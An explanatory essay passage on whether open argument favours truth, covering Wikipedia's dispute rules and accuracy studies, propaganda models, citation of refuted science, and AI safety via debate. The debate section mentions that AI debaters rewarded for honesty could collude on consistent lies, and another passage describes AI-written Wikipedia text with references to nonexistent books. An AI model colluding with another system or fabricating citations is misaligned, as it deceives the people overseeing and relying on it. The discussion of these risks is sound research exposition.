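The other 55%, about 400 manuscripts, came without such code. If a specialist needed 20 hours to check each one, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Once somebody finds an error, though, it can still be easy to demonstrate. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that OpenAI had withdrawn the three over a sign error. Mathematicians agree that a proof with a broken step proves nothing, so a single wrong sign was enough reason to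 withdraw them.

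## Does adversarial editing make Wikipedia accurate and balanced?

Wikipedia, like a proof checker, puts most of the work on whoever makes a claim. Anyone may add a sentence, but other editors can delete it unless a published source supports it. In a well-known comparison of science articles, the English edition had somewhat more errors than *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Its articles on American politics lean mildly left on several measures. It is harder to establish how much arguments between editors contributed to either result.

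### How a dispute over a sentence runs

Suppose an editor writes in a town's article that its tap water causes kidney disease, and cites a campaign group. Another editor doubts it and clicks "undo". As Steinsson (2023) explains in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, the article then normally stays as it was until the editors reach a consensus on its talk page, a public page for discussing the article. They might settle on a sentence that says residents have complained about the water. If they can't agree, either of them can go to a noticeboard, where editors who have never worked on the article can join in.

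Either editor can also ask the whole community a specific question by opening a request for comment, which usually lasts about a month. An editor who took no part then reads the replies and decides whether there is a consensus, giving little weight to opinions that ignore the rules. According to Steinsson, a consensus usually takes about two thirds of the votes.

An editor can't keep restoring the sentence, because nobody may revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours. Administrators, whom other editors elect, can block people who break this rule. They can also protect the page so that new accounts can't change it. The last resort is the Arbitration Committee, an elected group of 13 to 18 editors, which can ban people from a subject. It mainly judges how editors have behaved and leaves them to settle what the article should say.

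Three rules determine which arguments count. A claim needs a reliable published source, editors may not use their own research, and an article must represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. Editors therefore argue about what published sources contain about the water, not directly about whether it is harmful. A chemist who has tested the water and found poison can't use her result until a reputable publisher prints it.

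### Why this is not open argument

A Gish gallop works badly on Wikipedia. An opponent can remove 20 weak claims with one click, and whoever added them then has to find a source for each. This reverses the imbalance that Brandolini's law describes, at least for claims that somebody notices.

Editors also rank sources: they have classed some publications as generally reliable and others as generally unreliable, and have prohibited most uses of a third group. An editor with a weak source can lose a dispute even if her opponent has no evidence that she is wrong.

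These rules can make an article more accurate even if no editor changes another's mind. Suppose newcomers propose 100 sentences, of which 60 are true. Reliable sources support 48 of the true sentences and 8 of the false ones, and editors delete the rest. The share of true sentences rises from 60% to 86%, although 12 true sentences are lost. The gain comes entirely from the quality of the sources. If the reliable sources share a mistake, the same rules will keep editors from correcting it.

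Wikipedia also has no separate judge. The editors who take part in a dispute decide it, and many of them already favour one side.

### How accurate is it?

The most famous test was reported in a news article in the journal *Nature*, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005). The journal's staff sent scientists pairs of articles on the same subject, one from Wikipedia and one from Britannica, without revealing which was which. In 42 usable reviews, the scientists identified 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

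Encyclopaedia Britannica published a long rebuttal and demanded a retraction. Nature (2006) refused. It admitted that nobody had checked the reviewers' complaints, and that in a few cases reviewers had been given excerpts to keep the lengths comparable. But it argued that mistaken complaints would not have favoured either encyclopedia, because the reviewers didn't know which one they were reading.

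That answers the charge of unfairness, but mistaken complaints could still make the two encyclopedias look closer in accuracy than they were. If 40 of the complaints about each were wrong, Wikipedia would have 122 errors and Britannica 83, a difference of 47% instead of 32%.

Later studies show how much Wikipedia's measured accuracy depends on the source it is compared with. In *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014), Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7% of the information was accurate, but the articles contained only 84% of what the textbooks did. In the same year, Robert Hasty and colleagues compared articles on ten expensive medical conditions with peer-reviewed research and reported errors in nine of them. Medical papers often disagree, so an article that contradicts one paper isn't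 always wrong.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Sina Semnani and colleagues checked the English Wikipedia against itself instead of an outside standard. They used an AI system to look for statements that contradict each other, and had people check a random sample. At least 3.3% of facts contradicted another fact elsewhere in the encyclopedia. At least one statement in each contradictory pair must be wrong, but the method can't detect errors that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts.

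Hoaxes are a harder test, because the people who write them are trying to fool the editors. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examined 21,218 articles that editors had deleted as hoaxes. Since 2007, trusted editors have reviewed new articles, 80% of them within an hour. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this review, and only 1% lasted more than a year.

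The hoaxes that got past the patrol were much more likely to survive. One that had survived for a day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", was officially rated a "good article" for about five years. Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles and asked them to pick the hoax without looking anything up. The participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to trust articles that were well formatted.

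The figures probably make Wikipedia look better than it is, since the sample can't include hoaxes that nobody has found. They also leave out false sentences in genuine articles. And they mostly measure how well the patrol works, though patrolling is closer to inspection than to debate.

### Do editors who disagree write better articles?

If argument improves Wikipedia, articles whose editors disagree should be better than those whose editors all think alike. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They then measured how politically mixed an article's editors were by the variance of these scores.

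Mixed groups produced better articles in all three areas, even after adjusting for length, number of edits, number of editors and their experience. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles and by a little under 2 for science articles.

The very large figure for politics is for a one-unit increase in variance, which is the difference between a group that agrees completely and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12%.

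The talk pages suggest how disagreement might help. The most mixed groups discussed a slightly narrower range of topics than the least mixed ones, but used a considerably wider vocabulary. Mixed groups also argued at greater length and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, but had fewer hostile outbursts. Editors who expect to be challenged have a reason to find better sources before they write.

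Shi and colleagues could not assign editors to articles, so good articles may attract people from both sides. Their measure of editors' politics was also rough. Among 28 American editors who stated a party preference, its correlation with that preference was only 0.35. The quality ratings came from a computer program that predicts how Wikipedia's editors would grade an article. Teplitskiy told Nautilus that the criteria include being readable, comprehensive and well sourced. A well-organised article with many citations can meet these criteria and still be wrong.

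### Measuring bias

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compares 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with Britannica articles on the same topics. It counts phrases that members of one party in Congress use more than members of the other, such as "death tax", which Republicans prefer to "estate tax". An article's slant depends on which party's phrases it uses, and its bias is how far that slant is from zero in either direction.

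Wikipedia's articles leaned slightly more Democratic than Britannica's and were more biased. But they averaged 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778, which gave them more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. The difference in slant was clear in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

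Heavily revised articles were more neutral, but the difference was small. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a 0.01 decrease in bias, while doubling an article's length was associated with a 0.02 increase. An article that doubled in both would therefore be slightly more biased on this measure. Greenstein and Zhu conclude that the average of 1,924 revisions per article is not enough to remove the bias, though the most revised articles hardly differ in bias from Britannica's.

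Wikipedia's average slant can also become neutral while individual articles stay biased. *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, a Kellogg Insight article on earlier work by the same researchers, reports that Wikipedia's political coverage drifted towards neutrality mainly because newer articles were less biased or leaned the other way, and only slightly because of revision. If an old article leans left and a new one leans right by the same amount, their average slant is zero, even though both are still slanted and no editor has corrected either one.

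David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, measured the tone of Wikipedia's political coverage. Rozado used the AI model GPT-3.5 to judge whether Wikipedia paragraphs used each of 1,628 political terms, mostly names of people and organisations, positively, neutrally or negatively. The language about right-leaning figures was somewhat more negative than the language about left-leaning ones. The groups with this gap included American presidents, members of Congress, judges and journalists. Rozado found no such gap for American think tanks, and a negligible one for British members of Parliament.

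Tilman Bayer reviewed the report in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps* (2024), published in *The Signpost*, a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run. He credits Rozado with mostly using existing lists of names, which made it harder to pick convenient examples, but objects that Rozado apparently never compared the AI model's ratings of these paragraphs with human experts' ratings. Most of the groups of names were also American, although people all over the world write and read the English Wikipedia. The results for individuals don't always follow party lines. Of the Western leaders in the sample, Tony Abbott had the most negative score and Scott Morrison was close to the most positive, though both led Australia's main conservative party.

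Bayer mainly objects to the assumption that an unbiased encyclopedia would be equally positive about left and right. Suppose a left-wing senator goes to prison for fraud and a right-wing senator doesn't. An accurate encyclopedia will describe the left-wing senator more negatively, and its editors could equalise the tone only by playing down the conviction or treating the right-wing senator unfairly. An encyclopedia that contained one flattering lie about each senator might score as perfectly balanced.

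Wording can also be biased without being false. "Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, so an article that always uses one party's term may contain no false statement. The choice of term still matters because readers may absorb that party's attitude along with the facts.

| What a study counts | What a perfect score means | What a perfect score could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that experts report | The experts find nothing to criticise | Errors that the experts also believe |
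| Phrases typical of each party | The article leans towards neither party's wording | False statements in neutral words |
| Positive and negative language about politicians | Equal warmth towards left and right | Missing scandals or achievements |
| Features of highly rated articles | The article resembles Wikipedia's best | False statements with good citations and layout |

Under Wikipedia's own standard of neutrality, articles should represent the views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence, so if those sources criticise one party more, a neutral article should too. The dispute is then over whether editors have chosen the right sources.

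### Who stayed to argue

The meaning of Wikipedia's neutrality rule has changed over the years. The homeopathy article used to report what advocates and critics each said, but by 2020 its first line called homeopathy pseudoscientific. Steinsson studied 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism. He rated each year's version of their opening sections on a five-step scale, from treating a fringe view as normal to debunking it outright. The clear trend was towards debunking, and no article moved the other way.

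His explanation is that one side left. In the early disputes, some editors wanted articles to present both sides and attribute claims to their sources, while others wanted them to state the scientific consensus as fact. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mostly punished editors on the more permissive side, officially for their behaviour. New guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medicine then gave their opponents more rules to cite.

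Each victory made the next one easier because the winners gained experience and allies. Five editors making three reverts each can undo a change 15 times a day, while two opponents can restore it only six times before they risk a block. Many editors on the losing side left, adapted, or were banned for breaking the rules. In 2017 a vote banned the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact, and editors banned 38 more sources over the next four years. Earlier attempts had failed, and Steinsson thinks the main difference was that many of the editors who had stopped them were gone.

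If he is right, the content changed largely because different people were writing it, and persuasion played a smaller part than one might expect in an encyclopedia that settles disputes by discussion. He found that many members of both camps voted the same way for years.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and wrote its original neutrality rule, thinks a faction won. In Encyclosphere's *Nine Theses*, he calls consensus an "institutional fiction" that hides legitimate dissent, and wants Wikipedia to stop using it to settle disputes. *Templates and sovereignty* gives this view some support, arguing that a fairly small group of users created many of the most important rules in five language editions and claimed their decisions reflected community consensus.

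Steinsson and Sanger largely agree that one camp prevailed, but disagree about whether that was an improvement. The change made the homeopathy article more accurate, however it came about, because clinical trials have not shown that homeopathy works better than a placebo. The case for improvement is weaker on politics. Steinsson describes the losing camp as more supportive of "conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism", but conservatism isn't a factual error. Losing an editor who thought articles on taxation were unfair is different from losing one who left because nobody would let him promote a quack remedy. Steinsson's scale measures how firmly an article rejects a fringe view, but doesn't test whether the rejection is correct.

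### When the wrong side wins

Editors can win disputes on Wikipedia without being right. Croatian Wikipedia has the same core rules as the English edition, but a small group of administrators controlled it from about 2011 to 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and reverted or blocked editors who objected. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) examines why this happened there and not on Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in size, age and language.

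*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* argues, based on interviews with people from the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia communities, that Croatian Wikipedia was a valuable target, gave few people access to powerful positions in its early years, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal procedures. The Serbian edition had editors with opposing political views, which caused more quarrels but made it harder for one faction to take over. The paper connects this to Shi and colleagues' finding that politically mixed groups write better articles.

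Editors who oppose a false claim can only protect an article if they can keep editing. An editor on Croatian Wikipedia who objected to a false claim had the better evidence, but the people she was arguing with could block her account. She could complain to the wider Wikimedia movement, but few outsiders knew Croatian well enough to judge the articles.

The English edition has many more editors, but few may know a given specialised subject. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a group of committed editors had spent years promoting a Polish nationalist version of events. They examined 25 articles and almost 300 talk pages and other discussions, and wrote that the articles played down Polish antisemitism and exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews. The articles often cited real books, so an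 editor who wanted to object had to know which historians were trustworthy and might have to read Polish.

Editors the historians had criticised rejected the accusation, saying the pair had misrepresented their edits and ignored changes that didn't fit the argument. The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative and in May 2023 banned three editors from the subject. The committee judges behaviour, so it didn't rule on which account of the history was correct. Klein objected that editors could therefore distort the past as long as they remained polite. The committee's defenders replied that a dozen elected volunteers are not qualified to settle historical questions.

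For about 15 years, the English Wikipedia stated that the Germans had run an extermination camp in Warsaw with gas chambers that killed some 200,000 people, mostly non-Jewish Poles. There was a concentration camp in Warsaw, but historians have found no evidence that it had such gas chambers. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported the story in 2019, after an editor noticed the error and began removing it from other articles. A historian could have shown all along that the claim was false, but for years too few people who could recognise the mistake were looking.

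### Inquiries and AI rivals

In 2025 American politicians began to question the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. In April Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney in Washington, challenged the foundation's tax-exempt status. In August James Comer and Nancy Mace, two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, requested records about organised attempts to slant articles, including identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had disciplined. In October Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation with questions about left-wing bias.

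An inquiry with access to private records might uncover coordination that public edit histories don't show. But many editors use pseudonyms, and some may stop working on controversial subjects if they think the government could identify them. If most of those who stopped came from one side, the articles could become less balanced.

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia with 885,279 entries written by its AI model instead of by editors who argue with each other. Comparing it with Wikipedia would be a good test of whether human argument helps if the AI hadn't copied a great deal from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the entries carrying Wikipedia's open licence were on average 90% similar to the originals.

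Grokipedia's articles were much longer than Wikipedia's and cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of those sources was rated reliable. The ratings came partly from Wikipedia's own editors, whose judgment Musk disputes, and partly from a separate set of reliability scores. Some of the difference is clear without these ratings. *What did Elon change?* counted 42 citations of the neo-Nazi site Stormfront and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars on Grokipedia, and none of either on the English Wikipedia.

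Researchers disagree about whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. *What did Elon change?* found that it does, but *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic and scholarly sources made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The two studies may have classified sources differently or sampled different articles. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research which found that both encyclopedias mostly framed political issues in left-leaning terms, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. None of these results shows which encyclopedia makes more factual errors.

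AI-written text has also entered Wikipedia. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff used detection software set to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. It flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024.

AI-generated text weakens the protection of the sourcing rule. A person who invented a claim used to have trouble supporting it, but an AI model can produce a neat paragraph with ten references, some to books that don't exist. Undoing the edit still takes one click, but an editor first has to suspect it, and checking ten references may take an afternoon. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that nobody had reviewed the AI's output. These signs include references that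 don't exist and sentences in which the chatbot addresses the person who asked for the article.

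## Does truth win in the long run if it loses at first?

A prediction that truth will eventually win can't be proved wrong unless it sets a deadline. The false claim about gas chambers in Warsaw, for example, stayed on the English Wikipedia for about 15 years before an editor began removing it. Someone who believes that truth wins in the long run could count this as a victory, but if the claim were still there, she could say that 15 years wasn't long enough.

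One testable version of the claim that truth wins in the long run is that, once the evidence against a false belief is public, fewer people hold that belief in each later decade, while true beliefs don't decline in the same way. Refuted claims that kept their supporters while the evidence remained available would count against this, as would true beliefs that lost supporters just as often. Speed also matters, because a smoker who died in 1955 could not benefit from people accepting the dangers of smoking by 1970.

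### Rediscovery and convergence

Mill, who denied that truth always triumphs over persecution, pointed out in *On Liberty* that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought people were often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment would usually stop either. Truth's real advantage, in his view, is that people will generally rediscover a true opinion over the centuries, until it reappears at a time when it can grow too strong to suppress. (A Catholic would not accept his example as a victory for truth.)

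Gregor Mendel's work on heredity fits this account better. Few scientists took notice when he published it in 1866, but in 1900 other botanists reported the same patterns from their own experiments. They could do this because the patterns were still there to be observed in plants. But people can also rediscover errors. Many cultures independently concluded that the Sun moves around a stationary Earth, because that is how it looks. Rediscovery favours truth only when the evidence people are likely to come across supports it.

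The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a stronger claim in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He defined truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree in the end. One of his examples was the speed of light, which scientists measured by several unrelated methods. Their figures differed at first but moved closer together as each method improved.

Peirce's definition of truth describes what would happen if investigation went far enough, so it doesn't guarantee that truth will win in practice. He admitted that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, and might even keep everyone believing something arbitrary for as long as the human race lasts. More usefully, he observed that separate methods of measurement tend to agree on the right answer if they are all fairly good, whereas there is usually no reason for separate mistakes to match.

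False beliefs can also fail in practice. A bridge built on bad calculations may fall down, and the engineers will look for the error. But the failure has to be visible for people to correct the belief. Doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years, partly because many patients recovered anyway and nobody systematically compared them with patients who hadn't been bled.

### Better methods of arguing

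In his Slate Star Codex essay on asymmetric weapons, Scott Alexander expects truth to gain slowly as people improve their methods. Either side can make a moving documentary, but he thinks careful argument gives a lasting advantage to whoever is right. He expects both sides to help develop careful argument, because each believes it will prove them right.

He describes a dispute over whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them hold those beliefs more strongly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found that it could, but Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found the opposite. The four researchers then designed a larger study together and found that corrections mostly didn't backfire.

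This kind of collaboration requires both sides to think they are right, because an advocate who knows her claim is false has no reason to agree to a fair test. Alexander also admits that good debate is slow, works on one person at a time, and reaches only people willing to take part.

### What a 52% advantage is worth

Suppose truth has a 52% chance of winning each encounter with falsehood, and the encounters are independent. The table shows the chance that truth wins most of them, both in this case and when its chance of winning each one is only 48%.

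| Number of encounters | Truth wins 52% of encounters | Truth wins 48% of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 101 | 66% | 34% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

If truth has a tiny advantage in each encounter, it is nearly certain to win most of a large number of them, but this helps only if somebody counts the results. After 10,001 encounters, truth has still won only about 52% of them. If each encounter was a different person making up their mind, about 48% of those people are wrong. Scientists count the results by combining many experiments, but most people never add up the arguments they have heard.

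People also have to wait long enough before deciding. Someone who makes up her mind for good as soon as one side is five wins ahead will choose the truth about 60% of the time, after 25 encounters on average. If she waits for a lead of 50, she will be right 98% of the time, but will need about 1,200 encounters.

The advantage mostly disappears if the encounters aren't independent. Suppose 1,001 readers take their opinions from 11 newspapers, with 91 readers each. There are now only 11 separate contests, so the chance that most readers are right falls from 90% to 55%. In the models in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a wish to agree with colleagues also generally made scientists less likely to choose the action that worked better.

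If truth wins only 48% of the time, more argument leads people further from it. Alexander says people have to believe that their minds do at least slightly better than chance, since otherwise thinking would be pointless. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it may be false for subjects on which most people share a bias.

### When scientists agree too soon

Philosophers of science have used computer models to study how a community of honest researchers can settle on the wrong answer. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the basic model in 1998, and Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). With doctors as the researchers, it works like this:

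1. An old treatment works 50% of the time. A new one is slightly better, but the doctors don't know whether it is better or worse.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. Those above 50% use it, and the rest use the old one.
3. Each doctor treats some patients and tells the colleagues she is connected to what happened.
4. Everyone adjusts her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.
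5. The doctors repeat this until they are all nearly sure that the new treatment is better, or until none of them thinks so.

If they all reject the new treatment, the mistake is permanent, because nobody is using it and so nobody learns anything more about it.

Suppose a new treatment works 55% of the time, and three doctors know that the rate is either 55% or 45%. Each is 60% confident that it is 55%. They treat ten patients each, and 3, 4 and 6 of the patients recover. If the doctors share all their results, they see 13 recoveries in 30 patients, and each doctor's confidence falls to about 40%. All three give up the better treatment for good. Results this bad or worse would occur about 14% of the time. If the third doctor had known only about her own patients, her confidence would have risen to 69%. She would have continued with the treatment, and her later results might have persuaded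 the others to return to it.

Zollman found that communities with fewer connections often did better because their members disagreed for longer and kept testing both options. But Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that this effect appears only when the problem is hard, because there are few scientists, small samples or little difference between the options. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated the process on a record of real people's contacts and on several artificial networks. A wrong consensus arose only in isolated runs on the harder problems, when everyone was connected to everyone else.

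Who talks to whom also matters. In the simulations in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), groups were most accurate when people could communicate a great deal and did not favour like-minded contacts. When people could communicate as much but mostly chose like-minded contacts, the groups became polarised and inaccurate.

### Misleading people with real results

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) added policy makers and a propagandist to this model. The policy makers do no research, start out doubting the new treatment, and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist reads every study and sends the policy makers only those in which the treatment did badly. He invents nothing, and the scientists are honest and publish everything. In many of the simulations, the scientists still became almost certain of the truth while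 the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

For example, suppose 20 scientists each try the treatment on ten patients, and it works 55% of the time. If the only possible rates are 55% and 45%, the update under Bayes' rule depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. The average study has a difference of +1, so a policy maker who hears from ten scientists gets +10 on average. But in about five of the 20 studies, more patients will fail to recover than recover, just by chance. These studies average about −3 each and total roughly −16. The propagandist sends her all five, so she ends the round at −6 and more convinced of the falsehood.

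She would have to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average. This assumes she counts a study twice if she receives it from both its author and the propagandist. If she ignored the repeats, nine scientists would be enough. With larger studies of 100 patients each, misleading results would be rarer and weaker, and two scientists would be enough even if she counted the repeats.

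For the policy maker who hears from ten scientists, waiting makes things worse, as in the 48% column. Weatherall and colleagues point out that a long scientific debate can help the scientists reach the right answer, but it also gives the propagandist more time to mislead everyone else.

A company can also fund its own research and publish selectively. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the treatment, but if the company treated each patient as a separate study, it could publish the roughly 450 failures and withhold the successes. Policy makers in the model also took longer to accept the truth when a well-meaning journalist reported one study for each side in every round.

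### How long smoking took

The model represents the tobacco industry's response to research on cancer. By 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. *Reader's Digest* brought the evidence to a wide audience in December 1952, and an experiment published the next year showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. In December 1953 the heads of the major American tobacco companies agreed to counter the research with research of their own. In 1954 the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and cast doubt on the others. According to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the industry's own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

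The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. The truth therefore won, but many people kept smoking in the meantime, and some died of it.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the industry caused. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was an established habit, even among doctors and legislators, and that tobacco companies made large political contributions, so acceptance might have been slow anyway. The case does show a weakness in Alexander's account. He would expect scientific research to favour the truth, but the companies used research themselves, and it favours the truth only if the audience sees a fair sample of the results.

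### Do scientists stop citing refuted work?

Science should favour truth in the long run, since researchers can repeat experiments and publish the results. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose main experiments other researchers had repeated. Papers whose findings failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those whose findings held up. The gap didn't close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the nonreplicable papers mentioned the failure.

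Many scientists apparently doubted these findings already. Before the replications, experts bet on which ones would hold up, and predicted the results well. But their doubts had little effect on what people cited.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found some correction in a larger sample. They followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations with its earlier trend. Citations were 14% lower than expected after the failed replication, and the gap grew over time. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't rule out other causes, such as new methods that made the old papers less useful.

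Other results are no more encouraging. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little evidence that citations adjusted after 95 replications in psychology. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* found a small drop in favourable citations to four well-known findings. A much larger database, FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, shows no apparent link between a replication's outcome and later citations, although its comparison is only descriptive.

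Even by the more favourable estimate, most of the error remains. If a paper would have received 100 more citations, a 14% drop leaves 86. If 12% of those mention the failure, about 76 don't.

Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a much larger effect. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared over 3,000 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers' average citations per year fell from 4.85 before retraction to 1.93 afterwards, while the other papers' average rose from 3.88 to 4.73. This is good evidence that scientists respond to corrections, but a retraction is more like an official ruling than a victory in open argument.

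Citation counts also don't separate trust from criticism. The 1998 paper that linked vaccines to autism received 642 citations in the 12 years before its full retraction and 867 in the 12 years after. Some of the later citations may refer to it as a famous fraud, though an automatic classifier found only eight citations that disputed it.

Obscure errors may last longest. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that retraction reduced citations more for papers that scientists had cited often. They had predicted this from a model in which people pass on a correction only to those who have already heard the false claim, so a correction spreads less when few people have heard the claim.

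### Do false beliefs fade among the public?

Most people have less reason than scientists to check their beliefs, and there is no formal process for retracting a rumour. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) repeated old American poll questions about 37 conspiracy theories, some of them decades later. Belief had fallen significantly for 15 theories and risen significantly for six, with no significant change for the other 16. On average, belief fell by about 4 percentage points.

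| Belief | Earlier poll | 2021 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% |
| The police conspired to frame O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% |
| More than one man was responsible for killing President Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| The government faked the Moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |

Belief in the theories tended to fall more when more time had passed between the two polls, as the long-run claim predicts. But people may simply have lost interest. Someone born in 1995 may know nothing about the hostages in Iran, and so have no opinion about a secret deal. True beliefs about the same events may have faded too, but Uscinski and colleagues didn't track those. Also, the relevant experts have not judged the theories likely to be true, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are false.

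The Moon landings are a better test, because the evidence has been public for over fifty years and the theory that they were faked is plainly false. Belief in the theory is rare, but it grew between 1995 and 2021 despite further argument.

### The truths nobody can count

History makes truth look more successful than it was, because people know only about the suppressed truths that somebody preserved or rediscovered. Suppose persecutors stamped out 100 true beliefs and later generations recovered 60 of them. A historian could list those 60 and conclude that truth always comes back, because she can't list the other 40. She also can't list the false beliefs that everyone still holds, so she can't work out how often error wins.

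Some kinds of truth are probably lost more often than others. If every copy of Mendel's paper had burned, botanists could still have grown peas and found the same patterns. But if a medieval king poisoned his brother, and everyone who knew died without writing it down, there may be nothing left to find. Peirce replied to cases like this that nobody can be sure what a long enough investigation would reveal. That may be so, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will find out about the king.

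## Can a debate be designed so that lying is harder than refuting a lie?

Researchers have designed debates that an honest debater can win against any liar, but each design works only for some questions and relies on assumptions about the debaters and the judge. The designers of an AI debate can look for rules that favour the truth because they control how the debaters argue, which nobody does in a public controversy.

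### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't evaluate. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, which stops working when the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. But they might still be able to tell who won an argument about the answer.

The basic game has four rules:

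1. Two debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance whoever said the most useful true thing.
4. Whatever the winner gains, the loser loses.

Training then adjusts the debaters to win more often. Both can be copies of the same AI model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, people can use the model's answers without holding a debate.

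Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The fourth rule is meant to prevent collusion. If both debaters earned rewards for honesty, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, because nobody can independently measure honesty.

The proposal depends on a conjecture: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is almost the reverse of Brandolini's law. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the conjecture holds in a particular setting. If it does, they hope both debaters' best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

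Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob, whether they are people or AI systems. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't add anything that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

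The judge hears only one line of argument and never sees a full list of each place's advantages. One line is enough if both debaters always choose their strongest reply, because the points they leave out would not have changed the result.

A debater can also win by refuting just one of her opponent's claims. This makes a Gish gallop a bad strategy, because every extra weak claim is another chance to lose. But the rule is unfair to a debater whose conclusion rests on many separate pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater presenting it has overstated that confidence.

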